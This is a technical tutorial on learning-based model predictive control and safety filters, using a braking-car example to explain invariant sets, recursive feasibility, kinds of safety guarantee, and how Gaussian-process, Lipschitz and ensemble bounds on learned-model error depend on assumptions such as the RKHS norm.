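# Learning-based model predictive control and safety filters with learned dynamics

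## Constraints, prediction and what it means for a controller to be safe

Learning-based model predictive control uses a model fitted to data to steer physical systems such as cars, drones, robot arms and chemical plants. The controller predicts where different sequences of inputs would take the system, picks a good sequence, applies its first input, and plans again from the system's new state. A safety filter is a related method that takes an input proposed by another controller, often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a reward), and changes the input if it would lead to harm. Both methods depend on predictions, which have some error because the model is fitted to finite data.

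Predictive control came out of the process industries in the late 1970s, where engineers wanted to run plants close to their limits without crossing them. Its combination with machine learning is more recent. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) counts 182 papers in the sessions that the main control conference has held on the subject since 2016.

### States, inputs and the planning problem

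The *state* $x_k$ is the list of numbers that suffices to predict the system from time step $k$ onward. For a car on a straight road with a wall at the end, two numbers do: the distance to the wall and the speed. The *input* $u_k$ is what the controller sets, here the brake and the throttle. The *dynamics* turn one state into the next,

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

where the disturbance $w_k$ collects influences that the controller does not choose, such as wind. *Constraints* say which states and inputs the designer allows: $x_k \in \mathcal{X}$ (the car is short of the wall) and $u_k \in \mathcal{U}$ (the brakes have a maximum force).

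Nobody knows $f$ exactly. A *learned model* $\hat f(x,u)$ is a function fitted to recorded states and inputs that predicts the next state. Schoellig and colleagues write it as the sum of a nominal model from prior knowledge and a correction from data. A *model error bound* is a limit on how far $\hat f$ can be from $f$, which holds either with certainty or with a given probability. Such a bound is hard to obtain from data.

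Model predictive control (MPC) solves the following problem at every time step:

$$\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{N-1|k}} \; \ell_f(x_{N|k}) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k})$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{0|k} = x_k,\qquad x_{i+1|k} = \hat f(x_{i|k}, u_{i|k}),\qquad x_{i|k} \in \mathcal{X},\qquad u_{i|k} \in \mathcal{U},\qquad x_{N|k} \in \mathcal{X}_f .$$

The subscript $i|k$ marks a quantity planned at time $k$ for $i$ steps ahead. The cost $\ell$ encodes the task, $\ell_f$ accounts for costs after the plan ends, and $N$ is the horizon. The controller applies $u_{0|k}$, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The last condition requires every plan to end in a *terminal set* $\mathcal{X}_f$. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) explain in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that planning for all future time would be ideal but no computer can do it, and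 that a plan that stops after $N$ steps may end in a state from which the system cannot avoid violating the constraints.

### A car and a wall

Suppose the car drives toward the wall at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2a) = 100/10 = 10$ m. At 8 m from the wall it still satisfies every constraint, but no input can prevent a collision. Even with the brakes fully on from that moment, it hits the wall at $\sqrt{100 - 2\cdot 5\cdot 8} \approx 4.5$ m/s.

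Without a terminal set, an MPC controller can let a vehicle get too close to a wall to stop. At a constant 10 m/s, a half-second plan that starts 8 m from the wall ends 3 m from it, and every state along the plan satisfies the constraints. By the time such a plan would reach the wall, no feasible plan remains.

If the model predicts braking at 5 m/s² but the car actually brakes at 4 m/s², the real stopping distance is 12.5 m instead of the predicted 10 m. A controller that plans to brake from 10.5 m will stop the car with half a metre to spare according to the model, but the real car will hit the wall at 4 m/s.

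### Invariant sets

The car at 8 m can no longer avoid failure. Control theorists formalize this idea with invariance. A set $\mathcal{S}$ is *forward invariant* under a given control law if every trajectory that starts in $\mathcal{S}$ stays in it forever. It is *control invariant* if, for every state in $\mathcal{S}$, some allowed input keeps the next state in $\mathcal{S}$. A control invariant set that lies inside the constraints is a *safe set*, and the largest such set contains exactly the states from which the controller can still avoid failure.

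For the car, with distance $d$ and speed $v$, the largest safe set is

$$\mathcal{S}_a = \{(d,v) : d \ge 0,\; v \ge 0,\; v^2 \le 2ad\}.$$

Under full braking the speed falls at rate $a$ and the distance falls at rate $v$, so

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}}{\mathrm{d}t}\,(v^2 - 2ad) = -2va + 2av = 0 .$$

The quantity stays constant, so a car inside the set remains inside until it stops. If the set is computed with the model's value $\hat a = 5$ but the car actually brakes at $a = 4$, the derivative becomes $2v(\hat a - a) = 2v$, which is positive while the car is moving. The car can then leave its "safe" set even under full braking. Invariance is a property of a set together with its dynamics, so a set computed from the wrong dynamics is not guaranteed to be invariant for the real car.

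The terminal set in MPC is an invariant set inside the constraints. The easiest choice is a set of resting states, since a stopped car can stay stopped. But *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) points out that shrinking the terminal set also shrinks the set of states from which a plan exists. If the car must be at rest at the end of a one-second horizon, it can slow by only 5 m/s, so at 10 m/s the problem has no solution, even with the wall a kilometre away. With $\mathcal{S}_5$ as the terminal set, a one-second horizon is enough from every state in which the car can still stop.

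### Why a feasible plan stays feasible

*Recursive feasibility* means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof is short when the model is exact. Benders and colleagues prove it constraint by constraint in continuous time, and *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the same idea in discrete time.

1. At time $k$ the solver has found inputs $u^*_{0|k}, \dots, u^*_{N-1|k}$ and states $x^*_{0|k}, \dots, x^*_{N|k}$ that satisfy every constraint, with $x^*_{N|k} \in \mathcal{X}_f$.
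2. The controller applies $u^*_{0|k}$. Because the model is exact, the system arrives where the plan predicted: $x_{k+1} = x^*_{1|k}$.
3. Shift the old plan by one step and append one new input, giving the candidate $u^*_{1|k}, \dots, u^*_{N-1|k}, \bar u$. The terminal set is control invariant, so there is an allowed $\bar u$ that keeps the state after $x^*_{N|k}$ inside $\mathcal{X}_f$.
4. The candidate satisfies everything. Its first $N-1$ inputs and states come from a plan that already did, $x^*_{N|k}$ lies in $\mathcal{X}_f$ and hence in $\mathcal{X}$, and the new final state lies in $\mathcal{X}_f$ by the choice of $\bar u$.

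So a solution exists at $k+1$, and by induction at every later step. The candidate only shows that a feasible plan exists. The controller doesn't have to use it and may find a plan with a lower objective value.

Step 2 fails when the model is wrong. If the system lands at $x_{k+1} = x^*_{1|k} + e$, the shifted inputs start from a different state than planned. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of the model, the largest rate at which its output can change with the state. Then after $i$ further steps the shifted plan can lie up to $L^i\|e\|$ away from the old one. The old inputs still respect the input limits, but the state constraints and the terminal condition are no longer guaranteed to hold. The old plan may have met them with no margin, and $\bar u$ was chosen for a state that the plan no longer reaches.

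The proof can fail without a crash, because the next search may well succeed and frequent replanning absorbs a good deal of error when there is room. But the search may start to fail only after a crash has become unavoidable. For example, the car that starts braking with 10.5 m left and plans with $\hat a = 5$ has slowed to $\sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$ m/s after 2.5 m, about a quarter of a second later. The remaining 8 m is exactly the stopping distance that the model predicts, and from then on the planning problem has no solution. The real stopping distance, however, was already 2 m too long when the braking began.

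Engineers must decide what the controller should do when the solver returns no input. They commonly *soften* the constraints, allowing violations but penalizing them heavily, so that the solver always returns some input. Wabersich and colleagues caution that the violations may persist, so the system may never return to the safe set. Benders and colleagues prefer to stop the robot and read the log rather than continue with the remainder of an earlier plan. This is sensible for a laboratory robot but of little use for a car that is already braking.

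### Safety filters

The invariance argument does not depend on the task, so a designer can move safety from the task controller to a separate module. This module, a *safety filter*, receives the state and an input proposed by the task controller, or *task policy*. It passes inputs it classifies as safe and changes or replaces the rest. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) divide the work of any such filter into monitoring, which checks whether the proposed input is dangerous, and intervention, which determines what to apply instead. They argue that both always rely on a *backup controller*, a fallback that could keep the system safe from the current state.

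They also show that an ideal filter would pass every input that keeps the next state inside the largest safe set, whatever the disturbance does, and replace any other input with one of these. Such a filter enforces safety for every task policy. It also doesn't reduce performance, since it blocks only inputs that no safe controller could have used. Filters therefore appeal to people who train policies by trial and error, because the policy can explore while the filter overrides its unsafe inputs. However, the largest safe set is hard to compute. Hsu and colleagues estimate that exact numerical methods for general nonlinear systems can handle only up to about six continuous state variables.

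In practice designers represent a safe set in one of three ways, and the car shows the difference.

- **Compute it explicitly.** Lay a grid over distance and speed, and work backward from the crash states to find every state from which a crash is unavoidable. What remains is the safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this.
- **Describe it by a barrier function.** The function $b(d,v) = d - v^2/(2a)$ is non-negative exactly on the safe set. A filter can then limit how fast $b$ may fall as the car nears the edge.
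- **Leave it implicit in a backup plan.** Store no set at all. Before passing an input, check whether the car could still brake to a stop after it. The safe set consists of the states where that check succeeds.

Wabersich and colleagues ran all three on a simulated inverted pendulum with a 3 N·m torque limit, while a hostile input signal pushed the pendulum toward its limits for six seconds. The explicit computation took about a minute on a laptop, on a grid of 101 by 201 points, and gave a large safe set. The barrier function gave a notably smaller set but smooth inputs. A backup plan of 20 steps matched the large set and interfered least with the proposed inputs, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation. With only two steps, it interfered most. The test was favourable to the filters because, apart from discretisation errors, the pendulum obeyed the equations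 they used. If the car's filter assumes braking of 5 m/s² when the true value is 4 m/s², all three representations classify the car as safe at 10 m/s and 11 m from the wall, although it needs 12.5 m to stop.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The gap between 5 and 4 m/s² is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data about fixed dynamics. Two cars of the same type differ in tyre wear and manufacturing tolerances, but each has its own braking rate, which engineers could measure with a few hard stops. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness that more data does not remove. If gusts push the car differently at every stop, engineers could estimate the distribution of gusts from a thousand stops but still not predict the next one.

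Many formulations combine model error and random noise in a single disturbance $w_k$. This is harmless when the safety claim covers every disturbance within a bound, but it matters a great deal when the claim is probabilistic, because a fixed error accumulates while random errors partly cancel. For example, over 20 steps of 0.1 s, braking that is always 1 m/s² too weak leaves the car 2 m/s too fast. If the braking error is instead independent from step to step, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², the speed error has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ m/s. Treating the fixed error as independent noise therefore underestimates the speed error by a factor of more than four.

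### What a claim of safety can mean

A *worst-case* claim says that $x_k \in \mathcal{X}$ at all times for every sequence of disturbances in a stated set $\mathcal{W}$. If the braking rate lies somewhere between 4 and 6 m/s², a controller that always plans with 4 is safe for the whole range, but it starts braking 12.5 m from the wall even when 10 m would be enough. The claim involves no probability, but it holds only if the disturbances stay in $\mathcal{W}$. On a wet road with a braking rate of 3.5 m/s², the same car hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, which doesn't contradict the claim because that rate is outside the assumed range. Hsu and colleagues treat such bounds as part of a system's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it has to work.

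A *high-probability* claim allows some failures:

$$P(x_k \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for all } k) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The strength of a probabilistic guarantee depends on the scope of the probability and the source of the randomness. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines its probabilistic level of safety as a *chance constraint* for each constraint at each time step, which is much weaker than the formula above. If a constraint holds with 99% probability at each step and the steps are independent, it holds over 100 steps with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. The randomness may come from noise, which is drawn afresh on each run, or from the training data, which might produce a valid error bound with 95% probability. In the other 5% of cases, the same invalid bound applies to every run, so the controller may fail on all of them.

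A *purely empirical* claim is based on trials, such as a car driving 100 times without crashing. If the trials are independent and run under the same conditions, this result rules out a crash rate above roughly 3% per drive at 95% confidence. It does not cover a different road, or a task policy that has since learned to visit other states. Filters that rely on a neural network's estimate of danger usually support only this kind of claim.

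Constrained reinforcement learning often works with something else again, a limit on expected cumulative cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} c(x_k, u_k)\right] \le d_{\max} .$$

Brunke and colleagues place a limit $d_{\max}$ on the expected sum of a constraint function in their lowest level of safety, where the method encourages constraint satisfaction but does not guarantee it. Let $c$ be 1 when a car hits the wall, which ends the drive, and 0 otherwise. With $d_{\max} = 0.1$, a policy that crashes on one drive in ten satisfies the limit. A very small $d_{\max}$ implies something stronger, because the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, but this requires the true expectation, not an estimate from a learned model. The choice of $c$ also matters. Brunke and colleagues' formula sums the constraint function itself, which is negative whenever the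 constraint holds, so a car that stays well clear of the wall for most of the drive can accumulate a negative total large enough to offset hitting it.

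## Where bounds on model error come from

A worst-case safety claim requires a set that contains the model error, and a high-probability claim requires a set that contains it with probability $1-\delta$. Data alone cannot provide either set. If engineers measure a car's braking rate at 10 m/s and 20 m/s, the two measurements do not rule out a sharp drop at 15 m/s. Every method for bounding the error therefore adds an assumption about the true dynamics away from the measurements, and engineers can judge some of these assumptions much more easily than others.

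From here on, $f$ stands for a single unknown scalar function, such as one component of the dynamics or the gap between a nominal model and the truth, and $x$ collects its inputs. The engineer has $t$ measurements $y_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$ with noise $\varepsilon_i$, fits a prediction $\mu$, and wants a function $\eta$ such that

$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \eta(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ at once.}$$

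The "for all $x$" matters because a planner compares many candidate trajectories and picks one with a low predicted objective value, which is often one whose true value the model underestimates. A bound that holds with 95% probability at any single point fixed in advance gives little protection for a trajectory chosen this way.

### Least squares with a known formula

Suppose physics fixes $f$ up to a few numbers, $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top\theta$, with known features $\phi$ and unknown parameters $\theta$. Least squares with a small penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ gives the estimate $\hat\theta = V^{-1}\Phi^\top y$, where the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the measured points and $V = \Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true parameters lie in the *confidence ellipsoid*

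$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V (\theta-\hat\theta) \le r^2, \qquad r = \sqrt{\lambda}\,S + R\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det(V/\lambda)}}{\delta}} .$$

Here $S$ is an assumed limit on the length of $\theta$. The noise must be *$R$-sub-Gaussian*, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. The ellipsoid is thin in directions that the data cover well. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the prediction error at $x$ is at most $r\sqrt{\phi(x)^\top V^{-1}\phi(x)}$. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) builds its error bound on a radius of this kind. The bound holds for all sample sizes at once, even if a controller chose the inputs in response to earlier measurements.

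The car with a constant braking rate is the simplest case, with one parameter and $\phi = 1$. If each hard stop measures the rate with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4 m/s², the average of 16 stops has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². An interval of ±0.2 m/s² around the average then contains the true rate with about 95% probability, and 64 stops halve its width. But suppose the brakes fade at speed, so that the car brakes at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s and at only 3.5 m/s² from 30 m/s. More stops from 10 m/s will narrow the interval around 4 but never make it contain 3.5. The ellipsoid covers errors in $\theta$ but not errors caused by a feature missing from $\phi$.

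### A Lipschitz constant and bounded noise

An engineer who doesn't trust any formula can assume less. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $f$ and let the noise never exceed $E$ in magnitude. Each measurement then confines $f$ everywhere:

$$y_i - E - L\|x-x_i\| \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; y_i + E + L\|x-x_i\| .$$

The bound at $x$ is the intersection of these intervals over all measurements. Control engineers call this approach *set membership*, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues credit a 2004 paper by Milanese and Novara with popularizing it (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024). The bound involves no probability. Suppose the braking rate changes by at most 0.05 m/s² for each m/s of speed, and the rate measured in a stop from 10 m/s is 4.0 m/s², with an error of at most 0.1. At 14 m/s the rate is then at least $4.0 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 3.7$ m/s², and at 30 m/s it is at least 2.9. The interval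 at 30 m/s includes the faded brakes' rate of 3.5 m/s².

The guarantee requires a lot of data. If the errors are well inside the limit, ten measurements at the same point leave an interval almost as wide as one measurement does, so averaging doesn't help much. The intervals also widen with distance from the measurements, so the data have to cover the whole domain. Covering a unit cube so that every point is within 0.1 of a measurement along each axis takes 5 measurements in one dimension and $5^6 = 15{,}625$ in six.

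If measurement noise is bounded by $E$ and two measurements differ by more than $2E + L\|x_i-x_j\|$, the assumed Lipschitz constant $L$ is too small. Data that pass this test still don't confirm $L$, because $f$ may be steeper somewhere between the samples.

### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The *kernel* $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel $k(x,x') = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\ell^2))$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two points can be and still have similar values. Starting from a prior with mean zero, GP regression combines the measurements into a posterior mean and variance:

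$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

The vector $k_t(x)$ contains the covariances between $x$ and the measured points, the matrix $K_t$ contains the covariances among the measured points, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance the engineer sets for the regression.

With a single measurement $y_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the posterior at the measured point has mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.10. One length scale away, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.80. Far away, both return to their prior values of 0 and 1. Epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the data, which is a large part of why GPs are appealing for control. However, the measured values $y$ don't appear in the formula for $\sigma_t$, so as long as the kernel stays fixed, even measurements that are very inconsistent with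 it leave the reported uncertainty unchanged.

### From a standard deviation to a bound

The usual error bounds have the form $|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$, and everything turns on the factor $\beta_t$. To find a valid one for a fixed, unknown $f$, theorists measure how complex $f$ is relative to the kernel. Each kernel generates a space of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). The simplest members are weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, and their norm is

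$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \alpha_i\alpha_j\, k(x_i,x_j)} .$$

When $k(x,x)=1$, one bump of height 2 has norm 2, and two such bumps far apart have norm $\sqrt8 \approx 2.8$. Functions that are large, or that vary quickly relative to the length scale, have large norms.

Without noise, the norm turns into an error bound in one step. The prediction error at $x$ is the inner product of $f$ with a function whose norm is exactly the noise-free $\sigma_t(x)$, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives $|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(x)$. Noise adds a second term. In the version by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most commonly used in this field, the bound holds for all $x$ and all $t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

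$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)} .$$

- $B$ is an upper bound on $\|f\|_k$, which the user has to know in advance.
- $R$ is the sub-Gaussian noise level.
- $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any $t-1$ measurements could reveal about a function from the prior. It is larger for kernels that allow more varied functions.
- $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the bound fails.

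With $R = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the noise term is $0.1\sqrt{2(10+1+4.6)} \approx 0.56$. This makes $\beta$ about 2.6 when $B = 2$ and about 10.6 when $B = 10$, so most of $\beta$ comes from the assumed norm bound $B$. Lowering $\delta$ to $10^{-6}$ adds only 0.15 to $\beta$. The probability $\delta$, which users specify carefully, therefore affects $\beta$ much less than $B$, which they have to guess.

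The dominance of $B$ is less extreme in newer versions. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires a $\lambda$ of at least 1 in the regression, far above the true noise variance of 0.01 in this example, and that inflates $\sigma_t$. A form that goes back to a 2012 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori avoids this, and replaces $\gamma$ with a determinant that can be computed from the data. As Jagdt and colleagues write it,

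$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det(I + K_t/\lambda)}}{\delta}} .$$

With $\lambda = R^2$ and half the log-determinant equal to 10, the noise term is about 5.4, so $\beta$ is about 7.4 for $B = 2$ and 15.4 for $B = 10$. A user can compute the noise term from the data and a noise specification, but cannot compute $B$ from the data.

### Bounds that treat the function as random

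A Bayesian bound assumes that $f$ is drawn from the GP prior, so it needs no $B$. At any fixed $x$, $f(x)$ then has exactly the posterior distribution that the formulas give and lies within $2\sigma_t(x)$ of the mean with a probability of about 95%. To cover many points, one can divide the failure probability among them. For 99% confidence over 1,000 grid points, each point may fail with a probability of $10^{-5}$, which requires $\beta \approx 4.4$. A continuity argument then extends the bound to the space between grid points.

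The probability in a Bayesian bound refers to draws of $f$ as well as to noise. If a factory built its cars by drawing their dynamics from the prior, a 99% bound would fail for 1% of them. An engineer certifying one particular machine has no such population, and that machine's dynamics may be very unlikely under the prior. For the usual kernels, a function drawn from the prior also has infinite RKHS norm with probability one, so it violates the bounded-norm assumption used when $f$ is fixed. Fiedler and colleagues consider the fixed-function setting the right one for hard safety requirements. But many who use that setting choose a constant such as $\beta = 2$, which is closer to a Bayesian bound at a single point.

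### The norm that engineers do not know

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) object to $B$ in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* because there is currently no way to turn what engineers know about their plants, such as masses, delays and rates of change, into a numerical bound on the RKHS norm. The longer 2024 paper reviews the known expressions for the norm. Some write it as a limit over finer and finer samples of $f$, which yields only lower bounds and needs exact function values. Another writes it as an energy that penalizes high frequencies, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number.

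The norm also depends as much on the kernel as on the function. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) list the exact norms of $\sin(2\pi x)$ on $[-1,1]$ under three Matérn kernels of differing smoothness as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. Another of their test functions has norm 1.5 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two.

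Implementations have set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4 and dropped $B$. Fiedler and colleagues tested this practice on 100 random functions on $[-2,2]$ with a known norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel of length scale $0.2/\sqrt2 \approx 0.14$. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy values, ran GP regression with the correct kernel, and checked whether the function stayed inside $\mu_t \pm 2\sigma_t$ everywhere. On average, a function left the band for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. This wide spread suggests that some functions left the band nearly every time and others hardly ever. All the measured inputs came from $[0,1]$, so many of the misses may lie far from any data, where the band is close to $0\pm2$ and a function of norm 10 can easily exceed it.

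They then checked whether bad bounds lead to unsafe actions, using SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller by trying only settings whose lower confidence bound clears a safety threshold. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with $\beta = 2$ tried at least one unsafe setting. The average across functions was much lower. The table gives their results for $\beta = 2$, for a proper $\beta$ computed with different values of $B$ at $\delta = 0.01$, and for LoSBO, their proposed alternative. Performance is the height of the final solution above the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible.

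| | $\beta=2$ | $B=2.5$ | $B=10$ (true norm) | $B=20$ | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, average | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs with a violation, worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final performance | 88.8% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 76.7% | 90.9% |

The theorem bounds the violation rate at 1% for *each* function. With $B = 2.5$ the average rate is below 1%, but the rate for the worst function was above 13%. Overestimating $B$ is safe, but it keeps more runs from starting. Three in ten never started even with the exact norm, and about two in three never started with twice the norm. An engineer who chooses a very large $B$ when in doubt may therefore end up with a controller that never moves. It's also hard to tell what counts as very large, because nobody has an intuition for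 the scale of the norm.

A correct $B$ is not sufficient either, because $f$ has to belong to the RKHS of the kernel in use. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, violations came back. (The two rates that they report, 12.57% of all runs and at most 943 of 10,000 for the worst function, cannot both be right.)

### Replies to the objection

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization) takes safety away from the GP. After measuring $y_i$ at $x_i$, it adds to the safe set every $x$ with

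$$y_i - E - L\|x - x_i\| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the safety threshold. By the set-membership inequality the left side is a lower bound on $f(x)$, so every added point is safe, with certainty. The GP still decides which safe point to try next, and $\beta$ becomes a tuning knob that affects speed only. For this reason LoSBO could run with $\beta = 2$ in the experiments without a single violation.

LoSBO had very good information in those tests, because the experimenters computed $L$ from the true function, added 10%, and knew the noise limit. For a real plant, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving $L$ from physics or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the value is credible. When safety is at stake, estimating $L$ from experiments on the plant doesn't solve the problem, because those experiments would already have to be safe. The advantage of $L$ over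 $B$ is that it is a slope with units, about which a brake engineer can have an informed opinion, but a false $L$ still invalidates the guarantee, just as a false $B$ does.

Others try to estimate the norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, generate $m$ random functions that fit the measurements up to noise and whose norms they can compute, and take a value near the top of the resulting list as $B$. A neural network's guess at the norm can only raise it. Their theorem states that, with confidence $1-\kappa$, this $B$ exceeds the true norm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ (a different $\gamma$ from the information gain), provided that

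$$(1-\gamma)^{m-1}\left(1+\gamma(m-1)\right) \le \kappa .$$

For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, 64 random functions suffice. The method worked on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum, but its theorem assumes that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The user creates the random functions by choosing how many extra bumps to add and how tall they may be, and lower bumps give lower norms. The real plant does not depend on those choices, so the true function's norm may not follow the resulting distribution. The method replaces a guess at $B$ with a guess at a distribution of norms, which brings back the Bayesian assumption in a weaker form.

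Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm $\|f\|_k$ from noise-free function values, without using random functions. The smoothest function through the values $y$ at a set of points has squared norm $y^\top K^{-1} y$, which never exceeds $\|f\|_k^2$ and rises toward it as the points become denser. For certain kernels, theory shows that this squared norm behaves like $c - c'h^{p}$, where $h$ is the largest distance from any point of the domain to the nearest sample. One algorithm fits this curve to results from increasingly dense grids and takes $\sqrt c$ as its estimate of the norm, and a second estimates an upper bound. For $\sin(2\pi x)$ under the middle kernel, where the true norm is 21.192, the first gave 21.190 and the second 21.288. The second estimate was at or above the true norm in all but one of the cases where the norm was known. The exception was the same sine under the roughest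 kernel, where the estimate was too low by less than 0.0001.

They also applied the method to a predictive controller for a chemical reactor. The unknown function there is the controller's own feedback law, which is to be replaced by an approximation that takes less computation. The estimated norm was 46.0, and an error bound with that value held at all 10,000 points of a test grid. The method requires noise-free samples, safe access to the whole domain and a dense grid, which limits it to few dimensions. A feedback law is ideal because a computer can evaluate it at will. Measured vehicle dynamics meet none of these requirements. Extrapolating from finitely many grids is also a heuristic, as they acknowledge.

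Two further papers from 2026 improve other parts of the bound and keep $B$ as an assumption. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, start from a weakness of the form $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$. Far from the data $\sigma_t$ is large, so the noise term is large there as well, although noise can hardly affect a prediction that uses almost no measurements. They write the prediction as $\mu_t(x) = y^\top h_t(x)$, where $h_t(x)$ holds the weight of each measurement, and bound the two sources of error separately:

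$$\eta_t(x) = B\sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x) - \lambda\|h_t(x)\|^2} \;+\; \text{a noise term that grows with } \|h_t(x)\| .$$

The noise term has versions for bounded noise, sub-exponential noise (which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise), noise with only a known variance, and correlated noise. The bound is looser when only the variance is known, because the noise term then grows with the square root of the number of grid points in the proof instead of its logarithm. In simulations with bounded noise, the new bounds gave smaller uncertainty regions than Abbasi-Yadkori's in every setting tested.

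They also ran a control benchmark with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, in which the unknown part of the dynamics is $e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. After 1,000 measurements, more states had a feasible safe input under their bound than under the two older bounds. But the interpolation formula shows that $B = 1$ is too small. The twelve points with $|x|<2$ at which the sine equals ±1 lie 0.31 apart, more than four times the length scale of 0.07 in the paper's kernel. At these points $K$ is therefore practically the identity matrix, and $y^\top K^{-1}y$ is practically the sum of the squared function values, which is about 4, so the norm is at least about 2. The comparison is still fair because all the bounds used the same $B$, but the 99.9% guarantee doesn't follow for this function. Choosing a valid norm bound is likely to be even harder for a plant engineer, who doesn't have a formula for the unknown dynamics.

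Exact GP regression on $N$ measurements takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, which is too slow for large data sets. Jagdt and colleagues instead approximate the kernel with $M$ sines and cosines on a fixed frequency grid, which reduces the problem to least squares in $M$ parameters. Their bound has the ellipsoid form with additional terms for the part of $f$ that the chosen frequencies cannot represent, and their limit on that part is again proportional to $B$. In a predictive controller for a simulated pendulum, the computing time hardly depended on the number of measurements, and exploration was about as good as with an exact GP. They set $B = 20$ for each of the two state components after estimating the norm offline from noise-free samples of the model error, which a simulation can provide but a physical pendulum cannot.

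### Neural ensembles

Many learned models are neural networks, which don't provide a posterior variance. Engineers often use an *ensemble* to estimate epistemic uncertainty instead. They train, say, five networks on the same task from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. The networks usually agree where data are dense and often disagree elsewhere, so disagreement can serve as a warning. The predictive safety filter UPSi uses an ensemble in a certainty test.

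Disagreement does not by itself bound the error, because networks with the same architecture and the same data can make the same mistake. If every recorded stop took place on a dry road and no input indicates rain, all five networks will also predict 5 m/s² on a wet road. Multiplying the disagreement by a constant is like setting $\beta = 2$, except that here no standard theorem specifies the quantity needed to choose the constant correctly. Conformal prediction can calibrate the constant on held-out data, but only for conditions like those in which the data were collected.

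A network can have a rigorous bound if the engineer is willing to assume a Lipschitz constant again. The gap between $f$ and the network $\hat f$ changes at a rate of at most $L_f + L_{\hat f}$, so

$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le |y_i - \hat f(x_i)| + E + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\|x-x_i\| .$$

Software can compute an upper bound on $L_{\hat f}$ from the network's weights, while $L_f$ has to come from knowledge of the plant. The computed bound is often very loose for large networks, and the resulting error bound may be too large for planning.

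## Robust and tube predictive control with a learned model

A model error bound limits how wrong a prediction can be after one step. A planner predicts ten or fifty steps ahead, so the errors add up and the dynamics can amplify them. *Robust* predictive control treats the model error as a disturbance that may take its worst allowed value at every step, and accepts only plans that would still satisfy the constraints.

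### How a one-step error grows

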